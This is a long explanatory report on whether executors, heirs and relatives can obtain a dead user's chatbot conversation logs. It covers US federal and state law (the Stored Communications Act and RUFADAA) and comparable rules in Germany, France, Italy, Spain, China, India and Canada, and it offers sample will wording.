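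However, the statutory definitions favour coverage. An electronic communication is any transfer of writing, images, data and the like by wire or similar means, and the definition does not mention a recipient. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn quotes Pell and Salgado's argument that a prompt qualifies "even if there is no second party or communicant", because Congress knew that people would upload data for their own later use or for processing. She adds that courts have for over twenty years treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, although only a computer receives it. Courts have also accepted search queries and information typed into online forms as contents of communications.

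The section on remote computing fits the chatbot's replies well, even though no human wrote them. It covers material "created by means of computer processing of communications received" from a customer, which fairly describes an answer from ChatGPT. It seems to cover chatbot memory too. On this first question, the case for coverage is much stronger than the case against it.

### Is the company a carrier or the recipient?

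The company's role is harder to determine. The post office may not open a letter it carries, but the person who receives the letter may show it to anyone. The Act similarly lets an "addressee or intended recipient" give lawful consent to disclosure. If OpenAI is the recipient of what users type, it can consent to disclosure itself, and users have very little protection under the Act.

Several facts support that view. Nobody else receives the prompt, and the company's own system writes the reply. In 2005 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the airline JetBlue had broken the Act by passing passengers' details to a defence contractor. The court held that an airline with a booking website is a business that customers contact over the internet, and provides neither kind of covered service. Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites is useful on whether a prompt is a communication, but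 it is awkward here because, under the wiretap rules in the same 1986 legislation, courts have often treated a website as a party to what its visitors send.

But JetBlue sold flights and processed data only so that people could book them, whereas chatbot customers come for the processing itself. The user submits text, the computer processes it and returns a result, and the company stores both for the user to consult later. That is close to what remote computing meant in 1986. OpenAI's terms also give users ownership of the text, which suggests that the company holds the log on their behalf. And few users would say they were writing to OpenAI, as the brother would have been if he had contacted Support.

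The carrier view seems better for an ordinary account, though a judge could reasonably disagree. Many practitioners accept it. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, reports that speakers on a 2026 conference panel agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of covered service. Brookings' *It's Time for Congress to Update a 40-Year-Old Surveillance Law* lists OpenAI with Google and Verizon among the companies that the 1986 legislation governs. These opinions come largely from people who defend the Act or advise technology companies, and Perkins Coie represented Meta in the California case described below.

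Two federal rulings from early 2026 involve access to chatbot conversations, but neither answers this question. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026) reports that in United States v. Heppner, a fraud case in Manhattan, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege does not protect conversations with a chatbot. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million de-identified chats. According to an opinion piece on Common Dreams, he reasoned that users had voluntarily disclosed the contents to a platform that kept them in the ordinary course of business. A lawyer arguing that OpenAI is the recipient of users' chats would quote that reasoning, but Stein was weighing users' privacy, not interpreting section 2702.

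### Does training on the chats remove the protection?

Even if OpenAI is a carrier, it has permission to train its models on chats as well as store and reply to them. Lawyers disagree about whether a company with that permission still holds the log "solely" to provide storage or processing.

The closest decision also concerned a dead man's accounts. Adrian Pina faced trial in San Diego for murdering his brother Samuel. Hoping to show that Samuel was violent, Pina's lawyers subpoenaed two years of Samuel's communications from Snap, which runs Snapchat, and Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram. Both companies objected, citing the Stored Communications Act. The prosecutor could have applied for a search warrant but did not want to. *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), a California Court of Appeal decision, held that the Act did not cover the companies because they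 had the right to use customers' content for their own business. The court ordered Snap and Meta to send the material to the trial judge, who would decide what Pina's lawyers could see.

Pell and Salgado disputed each step of the court's reasoning. They pointed out that two federal appeals courts treat messages kept for a user's later access as backup storage, which the Act protects, and that the definition does not require backup to be the company's only purpose. They argued that selecting advertisements or scanning for malware is itself a form of processing. They also argued that almost everything a commercial company does has some profit motive, so the court's test could strip protection from nearly every online service. Litigants could then seek strangers' messages in divorce or defamation cases, and companies could sell message contents to data brokers without breaking the Act.

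The law is unclear partly because of its drafting. The clause protects material that a company holds solely for storage or processing, "if" the company has no authority to access the contents for other services. Tani Cantil-Sakauye, then California's chief justice, wrote in 2020 that the passage was "hardly a model of clarity". She described a reading under which the ban does not cover a company with wider access. Pell and Salgado instead take the "if" to mean that the "solely" test applies only to companies without wider access, so a user who grants more access keeps the protection. Their reading avoids a large gap in the law, but it oddly places the broadest ban on disclosure on the companies with the most freedom to use messages. Cantil-Sakauye also doubted that many companies would start releasing private messages if the Act did not cover them, because their customers would object.

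The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and the parties had finished their written arguments by January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The case was still undecided on 31 July 2026, when the California Supreme Court (2026) last updated its list of pending criminal matters. A ruling for Pina would bind courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

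Training a model on messages is probably harder to defend than scanning them to choose advertisements. A company can at least argue that the advertisements pay for the user's own service. A model trained on the brother's chats will answer millions of other people, and the company will sell access to it. Defenders of the Act would reply that improving a service is part of providing it, as when a spam filter learns from everyone's mail.

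If courts accept the California reasoning, protection could vary by account. A user who had switched training off would have a better claim to protection than one who never opened the settings, although the company might still have permission to check chats for abuse. The dead user probably never imagined that this setting might affect who could read his conversations.

### What the companies and the police assume

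For now, the authorities tend to behave as if the Act applies. In 2025 a Homeland Security agent in Maine sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, and the supporting affidavit cited the Act's provisions on compelled disclosure. Pfefferkorn reads this as close to a concession that chat logs are protected contents. But she admits that the agent may have copied the language from a standard form for email warrants, so it is weak evidence of government policy.

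OpenAI's policy is to disclose user content to law enforcement only "in response to a valid warrant or equivalent". This is consistent with the Act, but it does not prove that OpenAI considers itself bound by section 2702 when a family requests a dead user's conversations, because technology companies also adopted such policies after a 2010 appeals court decision that the Constitution requires a warrant for email. xAI's policy is looser and mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

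If the Act does cover chat logs, whether an estate can consent to their release depends on whose estate it is. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, asked OpenAI for his conversations. Adams neither sent nor received those chats, so her estate could not have given lawful consent to their release. Her son's personal representative could have, at least under the Massachusetts reasoning. Similarly, people a user wrote about can neither authorize nor veto disclosure.

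Under the Act, a provider that relies in good faith on a court order has a complete defence if someone later sues over the disclosure. A cautious provider is therefore likely to ask the sister for an order even after a court has appointed her, and even for a release that the Act already allows.

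## What can an executor obtain under US state law?

Federal law allows a provider to release a dead user's messages, but state law can require it to. That state law is nearly always a version of RUFADAA, a 2015 model act. Under the act, a personal representative, such as an executor, can demand most of a dead person's stored files and a list of the people they wrote to, without showing that the person would have agreed. Getting the text of private messages is harder and generally requires the user's consent. The drafters did not have chatbots in mind, so an executor's access to chat logs depends largely on whether the law treats them as private messages, like email, or as stored files, like photos.

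### How message contents became private by default

In July 2014 the Uniform Law Commission approved an earlier version of the act that let an executor who could open a dead person's letters also read their email, unless the person had forbidden it. That version voided any clause in a company's terms that blocked access, unless the user had agreed to the clause separately.

Technology firms and privacy advocates fought the bills in the state legislatures, and the Uniform Law Commission's *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA* records their objections. They argued that email, unlike paper mail, is archived automatically, so an executor might receive a long history of correspondence as well as current mail. They also objected to legislatures overriding private contracts, and pointed out that a company that does not know who its users are cannot tell an executor from an identity thief. By the middle of 2015 only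 Delaware had enacted the model act, in a modified form, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Uniform Law Commission Revises the Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015).

The Commission negotiated with its opponents and reversed the default for message contents, and Google and Facebook endorsed the result. The objection about archives is stronger for a chat log, which can hold years of text that the user never meant anyone else to read.

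### What the act covers

A digital asset is "an electronic record in which an individual has a right or interest". According to the drafters' comments, this includes kinds of record "yet to be invented". A ChatGPT log qualifies because, under OpenAI's terms, users own what they type. The definition covers only the record itself, so an executor can use it to get a bank statement but not the money in the account. A custodian is anyone who carries, maintains, processes, receives or stores a user's digital assets, which includes every chatbot provider.

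The act then separates the content of communications from the catalogue. Content is information about the substance or meaning of a communication the user sent or received. It must not be readily accessible to the public, and it must be held by a company that offers messaging or remote computing to the public. A post counts as content if only approved followers can see it, but not if it is public.

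The catalogue lists each person with whom the user communicated, their electronic address, and the date and time. This is useful for email, because an executor who sees a monthly message from a bank can infer that the user had an account there. The Uniform Law Commission thought the catalogue would be enough for most of an executor's work. A catalogue of ChatGPT use would list ChatGPT as the only correspondent, hundreds of times. An executor might still learn something from the times, for instance that the user was typing at four in the morning in the last week of his life. The executor would learn more from the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations, but a title like "Chest pain at night" reveals the substance of the chat, so OpenAI could reasonably treat it as content.

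The act does not apply to an employer's digital assets that an employee used in the ordinary course of business. An executor who wants the chats from a workplace account has to rely on the employer's goodwill or on another law.

### Whose instructions come first

The user's choice in an online tool ranks highest. An online tool is a provider's setting, separate from its terms of service, in which the user says who may or may not receive their data. The person the user names needs no court appointment, and the law does not hold them to an executor's standard of conduct. If the user could change the setting at any time, it overrides a contrary instruction in a will. Suppose a man names his wife in Google's tool, divorces her, and then makes a will giving his sister access to all his accounts. Google should follow the setting unless he changed it or some other law cancels it.

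If the user left no instruction in an online tool, a will, trust, power of attorney "or other record" governs. The act defines a record as information that is on a tangible medium, or is stored electronically and retrievable, and the definition requires no signature or witnesses. An email from the brother saying that his executor could see his ChatGPT history might therefore be enough. The permission has to be for disclosure to a fiduciary, though, so an email giving permission to his sister would help her only if a court appointed her as one.

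Instructions of either kind override the provider's ordinary terms of service. If the user gave no instructions, the terms govern, and if the terms do not address access by fiduciaries, the act's default rules apply.

Peacock (2025), in *When the Dead Text Back*, criticizes how much this leaves to the companies. Most Americans die without a will, and people on lower incomes, women, and Black and multiracial Americans have historically been less likely to have one. The company's terms then apply, which it wrote in its own favour and most users never read. Companies also decide what an online tool offers, and the act doesn't require them to include permanent deletion. Peacock says little about the default rules, which give an executor some access when the terms don't address it. But the criticism fits ChatGPT well, because it has no online tool of this kind.

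### Making a request

The provider must follow the law of the state where the user lived at death, even if its offices are elsewhere. The documents a personal representative must send depend on what the representative is requesting.

| | Content of communications | Catalogue and other digital assets |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule | The provider withholds it unless the user consented or a court directs disclosure | The provider releases them unless the user objected or a court directs otherwise |
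| Documents always needed | Written request, death certificate, proof of authority, and the will or other record showing consent (unless the user left an instruction in an online tool) | Written request, death certificate and proof of authority |
| What the provider may also demand | Username or other identifier; evidence linking the account to the user; court findings, for example that disclosure is lawful and that the user consented | Username or other identifier; evidence linking the account to the user; an affidavit or court finding that disclosure is reasonably necessary to administer the estate |

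The representative has to make the request by letter or email. The drafters rule out instant messages, so a request typed into ChatGPT would presumably not count. Bank statements showing a monthly payment to OpenAI might help link the account to the dead user. A provider worried that disclosure would violate the Stored Communications Act can require the estate to get a court finding that it would not.

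The provider decides whether to give the representative access to the whole account, access to part of it, or a copy. The Uniform Law Commission expected that resetting the password would often be the simplest method. A copy is safer for a chat log, because someone with access to the account can alter the log, but the representative cannot insist on a copy.

A copy covers whatever the user could have opened on the day the request arrived. That should include uploaded files and the memory summary shown on screen, but not details the system uses without showing. The provider need not disclose anything the user deleted, even if it could recover the data, because the drafters took deletion as a sign that the user did not want a fiduciary to see the material. If the brother deleted a chat the night before he died, the sister cannot use this act to obtain it, even if OpenAI still holds it.

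A provider may refuse a request for part of a log if separating that part would be an undue burden. The uniform act's official comment gives the example of a request for "any email pertaining to financial matters", which would force the company to read and sort the whole mailbox. Either side can then go to court, and the judge may order disclosure of everything, nothing, or the material from certain dates, or may examine the whole file in private. The burden was obvious in 2015, when the act was written. OpenAI would have more difficulty claiming it now, since its own models could sort a chat log by subject, though they would make some mistakes. A request limited by date is still easier to defend than one limited by topic.

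The provider may charge a reasonable fee. The model act suggests a deadline of 60 days after the provider receives all the documents, but each state can set its own. Oklahoma adopted 60 days (Counsel Stack, *Oklahoma Statutes § 58-3116*, 2026). If the provider misses the deadline, the representative can ask a court to order compliance. A provider that ignores the order risks contempt, but the model act sets no fine for missing the deadline itself.

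A provider that complies in good faith is immune from claims over the release. The drafters had in mind claims that a disclosure invaded the dead person's privacy or harmed their reputation, their family or someone else. An ex-girlfriend who appears in the brother's chats would therefore be unlikely to win a suit against OpenAI for giving them to his administrator.

A representative can close an account more easily than they can get access to its contents. The provider must terminate the account if the representative sends the death certificate and proof of authority, and the representative need not show that the user agreed. At OpenAI, deleting the account also erases the log. If a court appointed the mother, she could therefore ask OpenAI to destroy conversations that she had no right to read. She would still owe the estate duties of care and loyalty, and would probably breach them by destroying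 evidence of a claim that the estate might bring. The family would benefit from agreeing on what should happen to the log before anyone applies to the court.

### The brother's chat log, with and without a will

The Uniform Law Commission illustrates the act with a person who dies with online bank statements, photos stored online, an email account and a will that does not mention digital assets. The bank and the photo service must give the executor access on an ordinary request. The email company must supply the catalogue of messages but need not release the messages themselves unless the user consented.

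A ChatGPT account has features of both the photo service and the email account. Suppose a court in a state that has enacted the model text appoints the sister as administrator, and she sends OpenAI a request with the required documents. What she gets depends on the will and on how the law classifies the chats.

| | If chats are protected content | If chats are ordinary digital assets |
|---|---|---|
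| No will or other instruction | The catalogue, unless a court directs more | The chat log, if it is reasonably necessary for the estate and the terms do not exclude access |
| A will that consents to disclosure | The chat log | The chat log |
| A will that forbids disclosure | No chat log, unless a court directs otherwise | No chat log, unless a court directs otherwise |

If the user left no will and the chats are protected content, the administrator has no record of his consent to disclosure. She could ask a judge to direct disclosure, which section 7 of the act allows as an alternative to consent. The drafting is awkward because the same section also requires a record of the user's consent, with an exception only for online tools. She could also cite Ajemian, the Massachusetts ruling on consent by personal representatives. But the 2015 revision was meant to make the user's own choice decisive,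 and a judge might well be reluctant to let an administrator consent for him after his death.

If the chats are ordinary digital assets, the default is reversed and OpenAI must release them unless he objected. OpenAI might answer that its terms forbid users to transfer their rights. The sister could reply that giving her a copy of the text transfers no rights. The act's rule for terms that don't address executor access would also help her, because a ban on transfers does not clearly address it. OpenAI could settle the point for future deaths by explicitly excluding executor access in its terms, which would bind every user who had left no instruction.

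The affidavit may be a greater obstacle. OpenAI can require the sister to swear that disclosure is reasonably necessary to administer the estate, and wanting to know what was on her brother's mind is not an administrative reason. She would have a better case if she were looking for an unpaid debt, the password to an investment account or evidence for a legal claim the estate might bring. An administrator whose only reason is grief might be unable to swear this honestly, even on the more generous reading of the law.

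A will that consents to disclosure removes most of the difficulty. If the chats are protected content, the will supplies the consent that both the state act and the Stored Communications Act require. If they are ordinary assets, the sister had a right to them by default, and the will stops OpenAI from using its terms to take that right away. The state act obliges a custodian to disclose even if it has no process for these requests, though the estate may need a court order to enforce that duty. The blog veda.ng therefore seems too pessimistic when it warns that such a clause will not bind a company without a process.

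The classification therefore matters most for the majority of people, who leave no instructions. If the California appeals court's reasoning about Snap and Meta also applied to ChatGPT, users would have less privacy from the company, but their executors would have a stronger claim to the text of their conversations.

### Which classification is right?

The wording of the act favours treating chats as content. It defines a remote-computing service as a custodian that provides computer processing or storage to a user, which describes ChatGPT. The definition does not include the word "solely", as the federal ban does, so on the text alone, OpenAI's permission to train on the chats makes no difference.

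According to the drafters' comment, however, the definition is meant to cover only content that falls under section 2702 of the federal law. If a court held that section 2702 did not protect ChatGPT conversations, an executor could argue from the comment that the conversations were ordinary assets, and OpenAI could argue from the text that they were still content. Comments are not law, although courts often consult them. Until a court rules, an executor should expect the provider to call the chats content and ask for proof of consent.

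Chatbot memory might not count as content, which the act defines as something "sent or received by a user". The brother neither sent nor received the notes that ChatGPT wrote about him for its own later use, so an administrator could argue that they are an ordinary asset even if the chats are not. It would be strange, though, if she could read the software's conclusions about her brother but not the chats they were based on. veda.ng treats saved memories and summaries as content along with the chats, and a provider would probably do the same, since the federal law seems to cover them as well.

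### Relatives whom no court has appointed

The act does not cover the sister in the original example because she is not the estate's representative, so any right she has to the log would have to come from other laws. Unlike a sister, a representative owes legal duties to the estate and answers to a court that can remove them for abusing the position. A company also has no good way to choose between the sister and a mother who wants the log destroyed.

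She may not need full probate, though. Many states let families settle small estates with a sworn statement, called a small-estate affidavit, which can replace a letter of appointment under the act. This could suit the family of a 34-year-old man who owned little. State law decides who may sign the affidavit, and if he had no spouse or children, his parents would usually come before his sister.

Appointing one relative as representative does not give the others access to the chat log. A representative has a duty of confidentiality and may not publicize what they learn in that role. If the father became administrator and obtained the chats, he would have to decide whether they were property to pass to the heirs, like a diary, or information to keep to himself. The act does not settle this, because access to a digital asset does not make the fiduciary its owner.

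### Which states have the act?

By April 2021, every state except Louisiana, Oklahoma and Massachusetts had enacted a version of RUFADAA, according to *(When) Will Massachusetts and Oklahoma Join the Growing List of RUFADAA States?* (Barlow, 2021). The District of Columbia had enacted one that year. Oklahoma's law took effect on 1 November 2024, according to Judge Balkman's *Oklahoma Enacts Seven Uniform Acts in 2024*. That brings the total to 48 states and the District of Columbia.

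The count includes Delaware, whose law is still based on the 2014 model, according to veda.ng. ThinkAdvisor's *Summary and Status of State Level Legislation on Digital Assets* (2024) lists that law as one the Commission regarded as functionally equivalent as of 2017. Since the 2014 model had the opposite default on message contents, an executor in Delaware should check the state's own text.

Massachusetts has come close to passing a statute. A House bill was ordered to a third reading in November 2025, and a related Senate bill went to the Ways and Means committee in January 2026, but neither had become law by August 2026, according to Annino (2026), in *Private Wealth 2026*. Executors there still have to rely on the *Ajemian* decision. ThinkAdvisor's list shows a separate statute in Louisiana, but Everplans' *State-by-State Digital Estate Planning Laws* shows none, so a family in Louisiana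 needs local advice.

No state appears to have amended its version in 2025 or 2026 to mention AI. The main question is whether conversations with software count as the content of communications, and legislators could answer it in one sentence.

### What to write in a will

Most of lawyers' advice on digital assets predates chatbots but still applies. Leigh Meineke, a Texas probate lawyer whom Barlow interviewed, recommends that a will specifically grant or refuse access. A clause that mentions only Gmail would not clearly cover ChatGPT. A general clause about "digital assets" might also be insufficient, because a provider could argue that it did not give consent to disclose content.

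veda.ng suggests a sentence that authorizes the executor to fetch or delete the contents of accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, including saved memories, or to decline them. Naming the companies avoids doubt about those four, but the user may have moved to another service by the time they die. A clause that follows the language of the act more closely, and covers both classifications, could read:

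> I consent to the disclosure to my personal representative of the content of my electronic communications and of all my other digital assets. This includes my conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and any other AI service, the files I uploaded, and any notes the service keeps about me.

A user who wants to prevent disclosure can write "I prohibit" instead of "I consent to". A user could also allow disclosure only from a certain date, which is easier for a provider to carry out than an instruction to leave out embarrassing subjects. A lawyer should check the wording against the state's version of the law, and the will should name an executor the user trusts to read the chats.

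A user may be willing to let their executor read their chatbot conversations but not use them to build an imitation of the user. Sheehan, an estate lawyer quoted in Ars Technica's *How to draft a will to avoid becoming an AI ghost*, had not seen any estate document that addressed this, but thought a will could forbid the executor to let others use the dead person's texts, voice or image to make such an imitation.

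A will becomes a public record once a court admits it to probate, so it should not contain passwords. Barlow recommends listing usernames and passwords in a separate letter and updating it as accounts change. For a chatbot account, the username may be more useful than the password, because the provider can ask the executor for it. A family that does not know which email address the user signed up with may have trouble proving that the account was his.

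## What rights do relatives have in other countries?

Outside the United States, relatives can sometimes claim a dead user's data without an executor or a will, but their rights vary by country. In Germany, heirs take over the account itself. In Italy, a sister can request her brother's data for family reasons. In India, she can do so only if he named her, and in Britain she has no general right to it. The leading court cases concern social networks and cloud storage, so applying them to chatbots involves some guesswork.

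The user's country also affects which company must answer. Under OpenAI's European privacy policy, the "controller" (the company responsible for personal data) is OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin, for people living in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For everyone else, including people in the United Kingdom, it is OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco.

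### Germany: the heirs inherit the contract

On 3 December 2012, a train entering an underground station struck and killed a 15-year-old girl. She had joined Facebook at 14 with her parents' consent. Her mother had the correct password but couldn't log in, because somebody had told Facebook about the death and the company had memorialised the account on 9 December. Friends could still see what the girl had shared with them, but only Facebook could open her stored photos and messages.

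The parents wanted to know whether their daughter had been thinking of suicide. They also needed evidence because the train driver was claiming damages from them as her heirs. A Berlin court ordered Facebook to give them access in 2015, but an appeal court reversed the order because of telecommunications secrecy. On 12 July 2018 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest civil court, restored the order. The judgment, *Digitaler Nachlass* (2018), has become the main European precedent on dead users' accounts.

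Under section 1922 of the German Civil Code, a dead person's estate passes as a whole to the heirs, including rights and duties under contracts. The girl's contract with Facebook entitled her to open her account, so her parents inherited both the contract and that right. Facebook's terms banned users from sharing passwords or handing over accounts, but the judges read those clauses as applying only while the user was alive. Facebook's rules on memorial accounts appeared only in its help pages and had never become part of the contract. The court added that these rules would have been invalid anyway, because they left the heirs with a contract they could not use and created a "data graveyard" that only Facebook could access.

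Some contracts are too personal to inherit, such as a patient's contract with a doctor. The court did not consider Facebook's contract one of these, because the company provided the same technical service to everybody and only the content was personal. It also declined to separate intimate messages from those with financial value, as some German scholars had proposed. Heirs already receive diaries and private letters, and the girl's parents would undisputedly have inherited any message she had printed out. It was also unclear who would sort the messages or by what test.

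The appeal court had held that telecommunications secrecy protected the messages the girl's friends had sent her in confidence. The BGH disagreed, reasoning that an heir takes the dead user's place in the exchange and is not an outsider to it. It also compared Facebook to a postal service, which delivers to a letterbox and can't control who opens the envelope. In the court's view, people who send a message to an account have to expect that its owner may show it to others, or may die and an heir may read it.

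Facebook's last defence was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since May 2018. The court held that the GDPR protected only the living, so it did not cover the girl's own data. It did cover her friends, many of whom were probably children, but the court found two independent grounds for disclosing their messages. Facebook's contracts with the friends required it to deliver their messages to the girl's account, and her parents had legitimate interests that outweighed the friends' privacy. Those interests included the right to inherit, the need to answer the train driver's claim, and the wish to learn whether their daughter had intended to die.

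German heirs inherit the user's contract, which includes the right to see the account, so they do not have to swear that they need the chat log to settle the estate, whereas an American administrator does.

The day after the judgment, Verfassungsblog's *Zugang für die Erben gesichert, aber viele Fragen offen* (2018) welcomed the result because it stopped networks from becoming sole guardians of the accounts, but described the court's handling of the legal problems as rough and ready. The court expressly left open whether a company could exclude inheritance in its standard terms, which matters a good deal for chatbots.

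### How the German ruling would apply to ChatGPT

A chatbot log seems an easier case than a Facebook account because no friend was writing back to the brother in confidence, so most of the arguments about correspondents don't apply. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is more like the doctor than the postal service because it adapts its answers to each user. That might matter if the heirs wanted to continue chatting, but it matters much less if they only want to read, because displaying stored text is the same service whoever is looking.

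The people the brother wrote about may have a better argument against access than the girl's friends had. The BGH relied on the friends' choice to send their messages to her account. An ex-girlfriend he described to ChatGPT made no such choice and probably doesn't know the text exists. A German court would have to weigh her interests separately. The heirs would answer that she could not have stopped them from reading about her in his diary.

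The sister would probably have no claim in Germany. If a man dies without a will, spouse or children, his parents inherit everything if both are alive. They would take over the ChatGPT contract, including the monthly charge, and could cancel it. They would also have to settle their disagreement over the log, but the father could ask for access even if the mother objected, because a single co-heir can generally demand performance for all the heirs. In the Facebook case, the mother sued on behalf of both heirs. If the brother had left everything to a friend, the friend would inherit the chats, since the BGH gave close relatives no priority over heirs.

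For a German user who wants to keep heirs out of their accounts, the law firm Noerr recommends leaving instructions in a will to close the accounts and delete the data, if necessary without anyone looking at it first. The user can appoint an executor to make sure this happens.

### Reading an account and using it

Facebook responded to the 2018 judgment by sending the mother a USB stick containing a single PDF of more than 14,000 pages. She complained that the file had no usable structure and could be searched only with English terms. The Berlin court imposed a penalty of €10,000, which the appeal court cancelled.

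The BGH reinstated the penalty on 27 August 2020. According to its *Beschluss III ZB 30/20* (2020), "access" meant that the mother must be able to move around in the account as her daughter had, but not actively use it. The court reasoned that the parents had inherited the daughter's contractual position and could not be worse off than she was. A data file could satisfy the order, if at all, only by reproducing all the account's functions.

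Unlike an American executor, a German heir can insist on seeing the account itself, so an export from the chatbot provider may not be enough. With ChatGPT, access to the account would presumably include the search function, project folders and memory summary. The provider would need a read-only mode so that heirs could not add to the conversations. A family that only wants the text might still prefer an export, which is easier to keep.

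On 30 December 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Oldenburg went further than the BGH and held that a singer's widow could post from his Instagram account as well as read it, because Meta merely supplied a technical platform. The singer had died in 2019, and his widow, who was his sole heir, ran the account until Meta put it into memorial status in 2022. Noerr's *“Unrestricted active and continued use” of social media accounts by heirs* (2025) reports that Meta apparently did not appeal, so the BGH has not reviewed this extension of its position.

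The widow's case was about a public profile with commercial value. Extending the outcome to ChatGPT would let heirs continue a dead man's conversations while ChatGPT's memory still described him. They would have little need to do so, since anyone can open a new account. OpenAI could also argue that a service that builds a profile of its user is more personal than Instagram.

### Data rights that survive death: France, Italy and Spain

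Other European countries give relatives rights over the data without making them parties to the contract. Their starting point is Recital 27 in the GDPR's preamble, which excludes dead people's personal data from the regulation but allows each member state to make its own rules. Van Kempen and colleagues therefore write that only living people can exercise privacy rights under the GDPR. This is correct for the regulation itself, but some national laws do cover dead people's data.

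France chose to rely on the user's instructions. The government's original 2015 bill would have automatically passed a dead person's data to the heirs if the person had left no instructions. The government then withdrew this rule, explaining in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° CL687* (2016) that data rights are personal and in principle end when their holder dies.

Under Article 85 of the French data protection law, people may leave directives on whether to keep, delete or disclose their data after their death. A specific directive goes to the company concerned and needs the user's specific consent. A general directive covers all companies, and was meant to go to a certified third party and into a national register. *Post-mortem data* (Chatellier, 2025), an article from the French data regulator CNIL, reports that the government never published the decrees needed to set up this system,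 although people can leave general instructions with a notary. Directives are little used, and CNIL's *Cahier IP 10* (2025) describes the 2016 reform that introduced them as still not widely known.

If the user left no directives, French heirs may obtain data that helps to settle and divide the estate, and digital property resembling family souvenirs. They may also close accounts and object to further processing. A poem the brother wrote with ChatGPT might count as a souvenir, but months of debugging would not, and a conversation about his fears is harder to classify. Somebody would have to read the log to decide. The German judges avoided this problem by refusing to divide the content.

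The sister's position is better in France than in Germany, because siblings in France inherit alongside the parents when the deceased left no spouse or child. French law also requires online services to tell users what will happen to their data after they die and to let them choose whether to pass it to someone else. OpenAI's European policy of 24 August 2026 does not mention death.

Heirs who have a legal claim have another route in France. In 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that an heir who inherits a dead person's right to damages can be treated as the person the data concerns, so far as the claim requires it. Parents who inherit a claim over their son's death could use that reasoning to ask for the relevant chats.

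Italy gives relatives more rights. Article 2-terdecies of its privacy code (Garante Privacy, *Codice in materia di protezione dei dati personali*, 2003, text current to April 2026) lets three kinds of people exercise a dead person's GDPR rights: someone with an interest of their own, an agent acting to protect the dead person, and someone with "family reasons worthy of protection". These rights include access, correction, erasure and portability. In a 2023 decision, the Italian regulator confirmed that the country had used the freedom left by Recital 27 of the GDPR and was continuing an older national rule (Garante per la privacy, 2023).

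The sister could therefore ask OpenAI for a copy of her brother's data without being an heir or having a court appointment, and OpenAI would normally have a month to respond. Courts have accepted bereavement as a family reason. On 9 February 2021 the Tribunale di Milano ordered access to a dead man's cloud account in urgent proceedings. The company had warned that its systems would destroy the data after a period of inactivity. OpenAI's inactivity rule for unpaid accounts could create the same urgency.

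But the article gives the mother the same rights as the sister, including the right to erasure. It does not rank relatives, so if the two requests arrived together, OpenAI would have no rule for choosing between them. The safest course would be to preserve the log until the family or a judge decided.

An Italian user can block these rights for online services by sending the company a written statement. The statement must be specific, informed and freely made, and it can cover only some of the rights, for example by forbidding copying but allowing deletion. The user can withdraw it at any time. The ban can't prevent others from exercising property rights that arise from the death or from defending their interests in court. It would stop a sister who was only curious, but probably not parents who needed the chats for a lawsuit.

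Spain's Organic Law 3/2018 is the most direct of the three. Article 3 lets heirs, and people linked to the dead person by family or a de facto relationship, request access to personal data and its correction or deletion. Article 96 lets the same people obtain content held by online services and give instructions on its use or removal. An unmarried partner can qualify, which is rare in such laws. Users can forbid access before they die, except to material that forms part of the estate. Because Article 96 refers to content, which would include the chatbot's replies, a Spanish relative has less need than an Italian one to argue that every line of a chat log is personal data.

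The French, Italian and Spanish laws may not all bind OpenAI, because the data controller for these users is in Dublin and Irish data protection law has no similar rule for the dead. The French law covers people who live in France even if the company is elsewhere. OpenAI Ireland could argue that the Italian and Spanish rules don't bind it, though a consumer could fairly reply that the company offers its service in those countries.

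### China: a right for close relatives

Article 49 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives the close relatives of someone who has died a direct right to consult, copy, correct and delete that person's information for the relatives' own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. The Civil Code defines close relatives as spouses, parents, children, siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, which excludes unmarried partners.

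In China, a sister would be on the list and would not have to be an heir. As in Italy, her mother could use the same article to ask for deletion. Disputes could center on the phrase "their own lawful and legitimate interests", because a provider might accept a request for financial records more readily than one based on a wish to understand the dead person. It helps the family that the user was writing to a chatbot, since the request exposes no one else's messages. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the request would normally go to a Chinese company such as DeepSeek. If the company refuses, the law allows the relative to sue.

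### India: only the person whom the user named

Section 14 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets a user nominate any individual, related or not, to exercise the user's data rights after death or incapacity. If the user nominated nobody, the act gives the family no such rights, and they have to rely on inheritance law or a court.

The section takes effect in May 2027, under a government notification of November 2025. An Indian user who dies before then has no nominee under the act, even if they named one in writing.

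Section 11 of India's data protection act entitles a user to a summary of the personal data a company is processing, and a nominee takes over only the user's rights. OpenAI might be able to comply by sending a few paragraphs about the account, even if a relative wants the conversations themselves. Erasure is a separate right, so a nominee could find it easier to have a log deleted than to read it. Companies would do better to offer nominees an export of the conversations. The act covers foreign companies that serve people in India, and the OpenAI company responsible is the one in San Francisco.

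### Canada: executors, and one rule for grief

Canada's model statute gives executors more access than RUFADAA does. The Uniform Law Conference of Canada adopted its Uniform Access to Digital Assets by Fiduciaries Act in 2016, after the American compromise on message contents. The Canadian act does not require the dead person's consent before an executor can read their messages. Users can still refuse access, and their most recent instruction prevails, so a new will can override an old account setting, which it could not do in the United States.

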